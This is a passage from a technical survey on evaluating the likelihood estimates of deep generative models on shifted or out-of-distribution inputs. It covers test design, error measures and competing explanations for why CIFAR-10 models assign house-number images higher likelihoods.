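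A photograph from another source comes with no such z. Using an approximate draw does not solve the problem, because a sampler that misses part of the posterior can push the supposed upper bound below the true value. Decoding an unusually extreme z to create a shifted input does not solve it either, because that z would be an exact posterior draw for a model with a wider prior, not for the model under test.

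The bounds therefore test the estimator on the model's typical outputs, where it is likely to do best. In the Gaussian model, only about one generated input in ten billion exceeds 9. With ten steps, the gap between the bounds averages 0.1 nats over generated inputs but is 3.1 nats at x = 9. On 1,000 generated images, Wu and colleagues found gaps of 0.6 to 1.5 nats for five of their six networks and 10 nats for the sixth, the larger adversarial network. They note that nothing guarantees the same accuracy on real images, let alone shifted ones.

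Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, propose a partial remedy for statistical models. They fit the model's settings to the real data, simulate similar data, measure the gap on the simulated data, and check that the algorithm behaves the same way on both. For a generative network, a tester could plot the forward estimate against the number of steps for generated and shifted inputs. If the curve for shifted inputs is still rising after the curve for generated inputs has levelled off, the gap measured on generated inputs understates the error on shifted ones. If both level off, the forward estimate is a reasonable reference, although it could still have missed a separate region of z.

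Even without an upper bound, the forward estimate can show that a fast estimate is inaccurate. If the forward estimate for a shifted image is 40 nats above the ELBO, the ELBO is almost certainly at least 35 nats too low.

### Choosing the shifts

No single test set represents all unfamiliar data, so a test needs several kinds of shift. Many ready-made sets come from research on classifiers. *ALSA* (2025), a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on shifted data, uses sets that differ in how, when or from whom people collected the data. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the test sets of OpenOOD, a public benchmark for outlier detectors. These sets contain only inputs and labels, so a tester must compute the reference log-likelihoods.

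| Shift | Examples | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| New collection of similar data | CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNetV2, newer versions of standard photograph sets | The size of the shift is hard to control |
| Different groups or later dates | Waterbirds (bird photographs), Amazon product reviews, research papers from later years | Many inputs may be ordinary ones |
| Held-out class | One kind of clothing left out of training | Requires training a new model |
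| Held-out dataset | For CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, digits, house numbers, textures, places | The datasets differ in many ways at once |
| Graded corruption | CIFAR-10-C, or blur and noise at several strengths | Real shifts may look different |
| Partly regenerated inputs | Images in which a model has filled in hidden pixels | The results may stay close to the training data |
| Longer inputs | 300-character texts for a model trained on 250 | Tests only the effect of length |
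| Matched pairs | A familiar and an unfamiliar molecule of similar size | The tester must decide what to match |
| Artificial extremes | Constant images, random noise | Says little about subtle shifts |
| Synthetic source | Data from a known formula | Usually much simpler than real data |

Liu and colleagues used regenerated inputs, longer inputs and matched pairs in the tests of marginal networks described earlier. Extreme inputs, such as constant images, are quick to generate. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) used them alongside images of house numbers to test a bound on diffusion likelihoods.

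A held-out class gives a mild but real shift, because its images come from the same collection process as the rest. Mondal and colleagues left out between one and five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with ten random selections for each number, and trained a new classifier each time. They note that leaving out too few classes covers too little of what might appear in use, but leaving out too many produces a network unlike the one people will use. The same trade-off applies to a generative model. Repeating the experiment with different classes also shows whether the result depends on one unusually easy class.

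Applying a corruption such as blur at several strengths is the simplest way to control the size of a shift. A test can use the same 500 images at every strength, so differences between images don't obscure the effect of the corruption. But the corruption can change the exact log-likelihood, so a rise in the estimate as blur increases is an error only if the exact value does not rise with it.

### Synthetic sources

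When the data come from a synthetic source, the correct answer is available however large the shift. In *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, Kucharský, Mishra et al. (2025) tested networks that estimate the marginal probability of a whole dataset under a statistical model, which is its probability averaged over the model's unknown parameters. One of their methods trains a network to return a distribution q over the parameters, then averages the log prior plus the log-likelihood minus log q over draws from q. This average is an ELBO with parameters in place of latent variables.

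In their simplest experiment, each dataset was drawn from a bell curve whose unknown mean had a prior centred on 0, so the exact answer had a formula. They trained the networks on simulated datasets and tested them on datasets with a true mean of 0, 5 or 8 in every dimension. The errors generally grew with the shift. For two sets of real data, which had no formula, they used bridge sampling, a slow method based on many posterior draws, as the reference. Networks trained only on simulations gave log-likelihoods that were too low, as expected of an ELBO with a poor q.

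Knowing where density should be high can be enough to reveal an error in likelihood estimates, even without exact values. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trained a two-dimensional flow to turn noise into points on a circle of radius 2, then added a third dimension with its own artificial motion. On a flat slice through the result, only points near the circle should have high density. The standard divergence calculation also counted the stretching in the third dimension and often assigned too high a likelihood to points away from the circle.

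In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) changed one quantity that should not affect how hard the task is. Their network is a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, but it is used here as a classifier, so it does not estimate the likelihood of an input as a generative model would. It receives 32 labelled points from two bell curves in 16 dimensions and has to decide which curve produced a new point. The best possible answer depends on the log-likelihood ratio, the difference between the new point's log-densities under the two curves.

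The two curves have means k + μ and k − μ. The direction μ and the offset k change from one task to the next, and k is a nuisance shift because it moves both curves together. The exact log-likelihood ratio for a point x is 2μ·(x − k), so someone who knows μ and k can subtract the offset and classify equally well whatever its size. Chaudhry and Gadkari trained the network on offsets with a standard deviation of 3 in each dimension, then tested it on offsets with a standard deviation of 9.

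| Standard deviation of the nuisance shift | Correlation with the exact log-likelihood ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3, as in training | 0.86 | 78% |
| 9 | 0.57 | 64% |

The best possible accuracy is about 84% in both cases, so the whole decline comes from the network. The same design would also suit a generative model, though this result does not show how fast such a model's likelihoods deteriorate. A tester could generate data in which a nuisance quantity, such as overall brightness, varies, then train the model on a narrow range of that quantity and measure the error outside it.

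### Choosing the measures

Let the error for each input be the estimate minus the reference value. Four measures cover most uses:

- The mean signed error shows whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low.
- The spread, or standard deviation of the errors, shows how much the error varies between inputs.
- The rank correlation shows how well the estimates preserve the order of the inputs.
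- The AUROC shows how well the estimates separate shifted from in-distribution inputs.

Estimates can have perfect correlation with the reference values but a large mean signed error, or the reverse. Suppose three ordinary inputs have reference values of −100, −110 and −120 nats, and the estimates are −130, −140 and −150. The correlation is perfect and the errors have zero spread, but every estimate is 30 nats too low. A detector that flags anything below −125 would flag none of the inputs by their reference values and all three by their estimates. Estimates of −115, −110 and −105 would have a mean signed error of zero but put the inputs in reverse order.

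An offset shared by all inputs is harmless if the user sets the threshold from the same estimator's scores on held-out data. But if the offset differs between ordinary and shifted inputs, it changes the detector's performance whatever the threshold, so the mean signed error should be reported separately for each group.

Pooling the groups can also make a correlation meaningless. Suppose the reference values and the estimates are both 1,000 nats higher on average in one dataset than in another, and within each dataset both have a standard deviation of 20 nats but are uncorrelated. The pooled correlation is then 0.998, which shows only that the estimates differ between the two datasets in the same direction as the reference values.

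Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, so it can be low even when the ranking is nearly perfect. In a second task by Chaudhry and Gadkari, the two bell curves had the same centre but different widths. The network's output levelled off at extreme values, so its Pearson correlation with the exact log-likelihood ratio was only 0.60, but its rank correlation was 0.98. Its accuracy was 83%, close to the best possible 84%. The output was therefore good enough for choosing between the curves but would have been a poor estimate of the ratio in nats.

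Relative error is a poor choice for log-densities because it depends on the unit of measurement. The length described at the start has a log-density of 2.3 in metres and 0 in decimetres, so an error of 0.5 nats is a relative error of 22% in metres and infinite in decimetres. Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues report relative errors for their Gaussian experiment, which show a trend but are hard to compare with results on other data.

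### What an AUROC can and cannot reveal

To measure how estimator error affects outlier detection, a tester should calculate the AUROC twice, once from the estimates and once from the reference values. Both are needed because a low AUROC from the estimates could also come from the model or from using density as an outlier score. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, give an example with almost no estimator error. They fitted a single multivariate Gaussian and three normalizing flows to images of clothing and used handwritten digits as outliers. The log-likelihoods from all four models were exact apart from rounding.

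| Model | Clothing test images (mean nats) | Digits (mean nats) | Model's own samples (mean nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 294 | −31 | 309 | 0.865 |
| Small flow | 613 | −517 | 647 | 0.918 |
| Large flow | 1,749 | 1,267 | 1,978 | 0.735 |
| Flow of a more flexible type | 1,906 | 1,943 | not available | 0.5 |

The model with the highest likelihood on clothing was the worst at detecting digits. A better average likelihood on ordinary test data therefore can't replace a test on shifted data.

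Just and Ghosal obtained each AUROC by fitting a logistic regression to the likelihoods of both datasets. This regression can use the outliers to determine whether high or low likelihoods are unusual, so a completely reversed ranking can receive a perfect AUROC. A tester should choose the direction before looking at any outliers.

The column for the models' own samples provides another check, which needs no outliers. If a model matched the source perfectly, its samples and the test images would have the same average log-likelihood. The large flow's samples score 229 nats higher than the test images, so it has substantial model error. A small difference is only weak evidence of a good fit, because a bell curve fitted by maximum likelihood always gives its training data the same average log-density as its samples, however badly it fits.

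### Reporting error against the size of the shift

A single average over all the shifted data hides where the estimate starts to fail. In the Gaussian example, the ELBO's error averages −3.5 nats over the four inputs in the earlier table, but it grows from 0 to −9 nats as x rises from 3 to 9.

A more useful report plots the mean signed error and the spread at each size of shift, starting from zero. The zero point shows how much error is already present on in-distribution data and so isn't an effect of the shift. Each point also needs enough inputs. With 100 inputs and a spread of 20 nats, the standard error of the mean is 2 nats, which is small enough to detect an offset of 10 nats but not one of 1 nat. Held-out datasets have no natural order, so their results belong in a table with one row per dataset.

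A companion paper under the same title, by Kucharský, Habermann and colleagues (2025), contains a plot of this kind. It compared two statistical models with priors centred on −2 and +2, and tested neural estimates of the log-likelihood difference on data centred anywhere from −10 to +10. The method that returns a distribution q over the parameters gave extremely inaccurate estimates almost everywhere. In the paper's separate plots for the two models, each network was reasonably accurate near its own training data, but every dataset was unfamiliar to at least one of them, which was enough to make the estimated difference inaccurate.

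### Keeping the final test separate

Researchers can use shifted data to choose a method's settings and to measure how well the finished method works. Using the same shifts for both makes the result look too good. Suppose ordinary inputs have outlier scores between 8 and 12, and house numbers score about 20. A threshold of 16 separates them perfectly. But if the outliers that turn up in use score 14, the detector misses all of them, and the original test would not have revealed the problem.

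*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) uses three datasets: the training source, a set of outliers for choosing the threshold and a different set of outliers for the final test. It repeats the procedure over many combinations of datasets and averages the accuracy, with equal numbers of ordinary and outlying inputs. One method tested was a threshold on the log-likelihood from an autoregressive image model. Tests with only two datasets gave over-optimistic results. With three, the accuracy of existing methods fell towards the level of guessing as the images became larger and more realistic. The paper recommends outlier datasets that have no classes in common.

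The risk grows with the number of adjustable settings. Mondal and colleagues tuned several detectors based on a classifier's internal activity, using different sets of outliers, and found that the choice of set could change which detector performed best. One detector with three settings had an AUROC of 0.72 on CIFAR-100 images after tuning on random noise and 0.86 after tuning on held-out classes. A detector with a single setting scored 0.90 either way. But with a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, the three-setting detector did better on textures after tuning on noise (0.96) than after tuning on held-out classes (0.93).

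Training the estimator on shifted data carries the same risk. For a given dataset, log prior plus log-likelihood minus log posterior has the same value for every choice of parameters, so if the value varies when q replaces the posterior, q must be wrong. Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues added a training penalty on this variation, which works even on datasets whose true parameters are unknown. They applied it to 32 datasets with a mean of 5. The estimates became almost exact for new datasets with that mean, but a small error remained at a mean of 8.

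The real data showed a similar pattern. In one experiment, the penalty used data from 8 of 15 countries. Estimates improved for all 15, but less for the 7 left out of the penalty. Testing only on the 8 countries it used would have overstated the accuracy for a new country. The companion paper also warns of overfitting to the datasets used for the penalty and recommends separate training, validation and test data.

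Before the final test of likelihood estimates, evaluators should fix settings such as the number of random draws, the solver's step size, the preprocessing and the threshold. The final test should also use different kinds of shift from those used for tuning. If the settings were chosen with blur at strength 3, blur at strength 4 is not an independent test, but a held-out dataset might be. If someone changes a setting after seeing the final result, the shifts in that test have become tuning data, and the new version must be tested on different ones.

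## Explaining why unfamiliar inputs can score higher than training data

An estimate can pass every numerical check and still rank unfamiliar inputs above ordinary ones. In the most studied case, models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assign higher likelihoods to images from SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a set of small colour images of digits cropped from street photographs. There is little doubt about this result, but researchers disagree about whether it comes from errors in the models or from what a density measures.

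### The original experiment

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained three kinds of model on CIFAR-10: a small version of the flow Glow, a variational autoencoder, and PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. All three gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs, including the photographs used in training. After training on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), all three also preferred handwritten digits (MNIST). These are Glow's average scores in bits per dimension, where lower means more probable:

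| Glow trained on | Training images | Test images, same source | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

Images of house numbers have log-likelihoods about 2,290 nats per image higher than CIFAR-10 test images. They scored higher as a group, so a few extreme images could not have caused the difference.

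In the reversed pairing, a Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods, as it should. But a Glow trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than faces. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave house numbers much higher likelihoods than ImageNet images, and CIFAR-10 slightly higher ones. The CIFAR-10 model gave its highest likelihoods to images of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

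Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. House numbers scored higher throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. When they split Glow's log-likelihood into its two terms, the noise-density term was slightly lower for house numbers, but the volume-change term was much higher. Yet house numbers still scored higher when they trained a version of Glow in which the volume change is the same for every input.

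### How widely the result holds

Later models give the same result. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) tested Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) tested a diffusion model and a spline flow in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. The spline flow's coupling layers use flexible curves in place of scales and shifts. The table shows the AUROC with the raw log-likelihood as the outlier score.

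| Model | Trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers as outliers | Trained on house numbers, CIFAR-10 as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.088 | 0.983 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.126 | 0.979 |
| Spline flow | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion model | 0.064 | 0.996 |

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) found the same ranking with another diffusion model, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) found it again.

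Estimator error does not explain the diffusion result. Kamkari and colleagues normally used a coarse setting of 25 solver steps and 25 random probes. They then held the probes at 500 while adding steps, and the steps at 500 while adding probes. The estimates became more precise, but house numbers still scored higher. In separate runs, the AUROC hardly changed, except that adding steps made digits slightly harder to distinguish from clothing. Failed inversion does not explain the spline flow's results either. Kamkari and colleagues found that their spline flows could fully reconstruct unfamiliar images, such as house numbers given to a model trained on faces.

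The effect is rarer in tabular data than in images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. The flow had the highest average AUROC of 14 detectors, 0.858 against 0.836 for the runner-up. They count a result as a failure only if enough other detectors beat the flow by more than a set margin, because a low AUROC may just mean that the outliers are hard to find. This standard is lenient. On the yeast dataset, the flow scored below 0.5 without counting as a failure, because most of the other detectors did too. Kim and colleagues also chose each detector's settings to maximise its average AUROC on the same datasets, so all the averages are inflated.

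### High density with little probability

Even a perfect model can assign a higher likelihood to inputs that the data source never produces than to typical samples. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian described earlier, the log-likelihood at the centre is 1,536 nats higher than that of an average sample.

Suppose a shifted source has the same centre but half the standard deviation, as would happen if we halved the contrast of every image. The Gaussian's log-density is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre. The squared distance averages 3,072 for ordinary samples and 768 for these inputs, so these inputs score (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 nats higher on average. The log-densities of ordinary samples have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so practically every low-contrast input outscores every ordinary one, and the AUROC is essentially zero.

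The Gaussian almost never produces an input so close to its centre. Halving the distance from the centre multiplies the density by e¹¹⁵² but divides the volume of the ball within that distance by e²¹²⁹, so the probability of drawing a sample from the smaller ball is below e⁻⁹⁷⁷.

The typical set contains the inputs whose log-density lies within a chosen margin of the average, which is minus the entropy. The original definition concerns long sequences of independent draws, whose average log-density settles near that value. An image also has many pixels, but they are not independent, so the definition applies only loosely. For the Gaussian, a margin of 120 nats includes about 99.8% of samples but excludes both the centre and the low-contrast inputs. On this account, house numbers, like the low-contrast inputs, have a high density under the CIFAR-10 source but lie outside its typical set. This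 idea motivated outlier tests that flag unusually high scores as well as low ones.

Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. They approximated the log-likelihood near the average image by a quadratic. Under this approximation, if two sources have the same mean, the difference in their average scores depends only on the curvature and the difference in their variances. For Glow with a constant volume change, the curvature is negative whatever the network's parameters, so the source with less variance should score higher. Images of house numbers have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs, but less variance. Their variances, summed over pixel positions, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. As the approximation predicts, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihoods of both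 datasets. But the approximation is crude away from the average image, and the argument that the curvature is always negative does not cover ordinary Glow.

### Predictable sources score higher

The entropy formula given earlier applies to distributions of any shape. For a shifted source s and a model m, log m(x) equals log s(x) minus log [s(x)/m(x)], so the average score over s is −H(s) − KL(s‖m). In the Gaussian example, halving the standard deviation lowers the entropy by 3,072 × log 2 = 2,129 nats. Subtracting the KL divergence of 977 nats leaves the advantage of 1,152 nats.

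A higher average score for shifted inputs doesn't guarantee that most of them outscore ordinary inputs, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show when they do. Let μ be the difference between the two average scores and v the sum of the variances of the two sets of scores. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random shifted input outscores a random ordinary one with probability at least 1 − v/μ². Here v is 1,632, so the probability is at least 99.8%.

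Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms on real images because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but the scores that Nalisnick and colleagues published give a rough bound on the divergence term. Their Glow trained on house numbers scored 2.057 bits per dimension on held-out house numbers, and no model's average score can be lower than the entropy. The CIFAR-10 model scored 2.389 on the same images, so its divergence term is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or 707 nats per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits house numbers much less well than a model trained on them, but it still assigns them higher likelihoods than the photographs because house numbers are so predictable.

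Kim tested the role of entropy by adding noise to inputs, with more noise for inputs that looked less like a stored set of in-distribution images. This restored the expected ranking, even when the flow received only noise in place of the image. In that case, the comparison with the stored images must have supplied all the information about which inputs were unfamiliar.

The formula does not explain why the divergence isn't much larger. If the CIFAR-10 source could never produce a house number, a perfect model would assign house numbers zero density, and the divergence would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that the finite scores of real models suggest some model error.

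### What the networks learn

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traces the high scores to the coupling layers. In the paper's flows, each layer adds a shift to half of the values and then multiplies them by a scale. Large scales raise the log-determinant, but they also push the outputs away from zero, into regions where the Gaussian density is low. The layer avoids that penalty if the shift nearly cancels the values before they are scaled, so the network has to predict them from the other half.

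If the shift leaves a typical error of r, the best scale is 1/r, which adds −log r to the log-determinant for each value. Halving the error raises the log-determinant by 0.69 nats per value, or about 1,065 nats if a layer changes half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and the standard checkerboard arrangement puts every changed pixel next to unchanged ones. The network can therefore predict most pixels from their neighbours without any information about what the image shows, and smooth images are the easiest to predict. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on images of clothing also predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well.

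The researchers found a second mechanism when they made each layer predict one half of the image, top or bottom, from the other. The first layer predicted the bottom of a digit poorly, but the later layers' predictions were almost perfect. The network was trained only on clothing, so it could not have learned how to complete a digit. Instead, the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it.

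To block both mechanisms, Kirichenko and colleagues put a narrow bottleneck in the networks that compute scales and shifts. For the clothing model, the likelihood of digits fell below that of clothing, while the likelihood of clothing stayed about the same. For a model of faces, house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces, though the gap shrank.

Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how much of the likelihood comes from such local features. They compared each pixel with the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, estimated how common each difference is, and summed the log-frequencies over the image. This score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's log-likelihood. They also combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The amplitudes set the amount of coarse and fine detail, and the phases carry most of the recognisable shapes. The likelihood of the combined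 image had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, on house numbers and on a broad collection of web images ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96. House numbers get higher likelihoods whichever dataset the model was trained on, and this bias largely explains the high AUROC of a model trained on house numbers.

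Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found a similar ranking within the CIFAR-10 test set. Images that compress to small JPEG files tend to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, an autoregressive transformer. They also retrained models on only the lowest-scoring training image, a complex one. The new rankings still correlated with the originals at 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow and 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT, so the higher scores for simple images can't depend on having many such images in the training data. One network, the image-recognition model DINOv2, ranked the images differently. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of CIFAR-10 images, but their density score for such networks is not a normalised likelihood in any case.

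Changing a model's architecture can change which dataset scores higher. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions, which apply the same small filters across the image, with fully connected layers. The AUROC for distinguishing clothing from digits rose from 0.15 to 0.81, even though the score on clothing worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension.

Changing the input can have a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features from an image classifier instead of on pixels. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 features distinguished CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.73, and flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers detected the other datasets almost perfectly. Kim and colleagues attribute flows' success on tabular data to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between columns. But the classifier features have more than half as many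 dimensions as the pixels, so high dimensionality alone does not cause the failure.

### Data that vary in few directions

Models trained on CIFAR-10 never seem to generate images of house numbers, even though they assign these images high likelihoods. Kamkari and colleagues explain this with a mixture of two bell curves in three dimensions. The ordinary cluster is shaped like a sheet of paper, with a spread of σ in two directions and a tiny spread ε in the third. The outlying cluster is shaped like a thread, with a spread of σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and holds only a small share δ of the probability.

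The density at the centre of each cluster is proportional to its share of the probability divided by the product of its spreads. This is about 1/(σ²ε) for the sheet and δ/(σε²) for the thread, so the thread is denser whenever ε is less than σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the thread is 100 times as dense as the sheet, although only one sample in a million comes from the thread.

The local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which data can vary around a point, which is two on the sheet and one on the thread. Kamkari and colleagues propose that images of house numbers vary in fewer directions than photographs do, so a model can give the house numbers a high density but hardly any probability. If the unfamiliar images varied in more directions than the training data, a high density would mean a lot of probability, and the model would generate such images. This would explain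 why the effect appears only when the unfamiliar data are simpler.

To estimate the dimension for a flow, they count the directions in which the map from noise to images stretches by more than a small threshold. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and evaluate the score network at each noisy copy. The scores point back towards the data, so the data vary along the directions that the scores do not span. The threshold in both cases comes from the training images. Their detector accepts an input only if its likelihood and its dimension are both high enough.

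| Trained on | Outliers | Flow, likelihood only | Flow, both scores | Diffusion, likelihood only | Diffusion, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

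These AUROC values are optimistic because, at every false alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues use the pair of thresholds that catches the most outliers, which nobody can pick without knowing the outliers. When thresholds are chosen this way, adding a second score can never lower the AUROC. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the dimension alone scores 0.936 on house numbers, the same as both scores together. When the two datasets are swapped, the dimension alone scores 0.014, and the combined result comes entirely from the likelihood. The method is also sensitive to how the dimension is estimated, and the 0.936 drops to about 0.73 when the estimate uses either of two fixed thresholds.

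Still, the estimated dimension separates house numbers from photographs, as the explanation requires. It barely separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, which is unsurprising because both contain similarly varied photographs. House numbers have both low dimension and smooth local texture, so the results cannot show which of the two raises the density. Kamkari and colleagues treat the two explanations as complementary. In their view, the architecture determines which inputs receive unwarranted density, and the low dimension explains how those inputs can have high density without affecting what the model generates.

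### Is the model at fault?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the high scores of unfamiliar inputs to model error. They argue that nobody would expect to draw an image of a house number from the distribution that produced CIFAR-10, even after infinitely many draws, so the true density of such images under that distribution is zero and any positive density a model assigns them is a mistake.

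A model can make this mistake by misplacing very little probability. In their example, a source spreads its probability evenly over a million possible inputs, and the outliers come from 10,000 others. A model that moves 1% of the probability to the outliers gives each of them 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ it gives each ordinary input. The average score on ordinary inputs falls by only 0.01 nats, and 99% of the model's samples are still ordinary inputs. If there are only 100 possible outliers, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to score them higher.

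A similar calculation shows how little error would be enough for an image model to score house numbers above photographs. Suppose the model spreads 0.1% of its probability evenly over a region of house numbers and the rest evenly over a region of photographs. For house numbers to score 2,290 nats higher, as they did with Glow, their region must have about e²³⁰⁰ times less volume than the photographs' region. In 3,072 dimensions, it only has to be slightly less than half as wide in each direction.

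Zhang and colleagues also reject the typical set as a definition of what is in-distribution. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set for 100 flips contains sequences with about 75 heads. It excludes the sequence of 100 heads, although that sequence is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the sequence of all heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so being small and highly probable is not a reason to prefer the typical set. This is a good objection to the definition, but a point of high density can still lie in a region with almost no probability.

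They also argue that the typical-set account has odd consequences. If the true source gives outliers a positive density, a wrong model can detect them better than a perfect one. They showed this by treating a trained Glow as the true source and fitting a second Glow to 40,000 of its samples. With faces as outliers, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the less accurate copy had 0.98.

Something similar happens with real data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) fitted a mixture of bell curves to a classifier's features for ImageNet photographs, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with one that has equal spread in every direction. The likelihood of in-distribution data fell while outlier detection steadily improved. Its explanation is that a density estimates how common an input is in one source, whereas outlier detection depends on whether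 the input is more likely to have come from another source.

The best evidence for model error comes from training against specific outliers. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and the flows then separated the two. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++ and found that the likelihoods of in-distribution images could stay high. A model can therefore fit the photographs well without assigning higher likelihoods to house numbers, though ordinary training tends to produce models that score house numbers higher.

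The low likelihoods of generated images are harder to interpret. Kamkari and colleagues' models usually gave their own samples lower likelihoods than both test images and unfamiliar ones. When the CIFAR-10 flow's samples were compared with images of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.014, meaning the samples almost always had lower likelihoods. Kamkari and colleagues take this as evidence against a poor fit, since the samples match the model by construction. The result does show that a model can give a high density to images it never generates. But a big difference between a model's samples and held-out images is itself a sign of model error, as with Just and Ghosal's large flow.

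### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that removing all model error would not solve the problem, because even exact densities depend on the coordinates used to record the inputs. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian example, suppose the software records each input as a distance from the centre and a set of angles. The density then includes a factor proportional to the distance raised to the power 3,071. The low-contrast inputs, which scored 1,152 nats above ordinary samples, now score about 977 nats below them.

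The problem remains even when the overall distribution is held fixed. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any two points in two or more dimensions, an invertible change of coordinates can swap their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. For evenly spread data, this change is a half-turn around the midpoint between the two points that fades to no rotation further out, without expanding or compressing space anywhere. Even a perfectly Gaussian representation could therefore have an outlier near its centre.

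They also give an example with ordinary pixel values. About one pixel in a thousand is white, one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, and the rest are spread evenly over a thousand nearly black colours. A density threshold flags the grey pixels, because grey has a density of 0.0001, while white and each of the nearly black colours have about 0.001. Most people looking at the image would instead pick out the white pixels as unusual.

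Zhang and colleagues reply that changing coordinates cannot give positive density to a point where the source distribution has none. If images of house numbers are impossible under the CIFAR-10 source, a perfect model will rank them last in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that any amount of Gaussian noise in either dataset makes every image possible. The noise added to pixel values in training would not do this, because it never moves a value past the next integer, but camera noise might.

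### Which claims are compatible

The entropy formula is an identity, so it is compatible with every other explanation. Zhang and colleagues, Kamkari and colleagues, and the typical-set account all rely on regions with high density but little total probability. These explanations differ on whether the true source has such a region around house numbers or only the model does.

Some outliers can have a higher probability than typical inputs even under the true data distribution. Suppose one photograph in a million is completely black because someone left the lens cap on. The black image then has a log-probability of −13.8 nats, whereas Glow's average for CIFAR-10 test images is about −7,400. A perfect model of that source would rank the black image above practically every other photograph, but a user might still want to discard it.

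If house numbers made up a share w of the CIFAR-10 source, their average log-density under that source would be at least −H(s) + log w. Given the bound above on their entropy, a share of e⁻⁷⁰⁷ would be enough for a perfect model to score them as highly as Glow did. Nobody could distinguish such a small share from zero by collecting photographs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of no overlap is untestable.

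The evidence on what causes the ranking in actual models is clearer. Flows trained on different datasets rank images in nearly the same order, and so do models trained on a single image, so the order depends little on CIFAR-10. Even if a perfect model would also give higher likelihoods to images of house numbers, the models tested so far seem to do so mainly because the pixels in those images are easy to predict.

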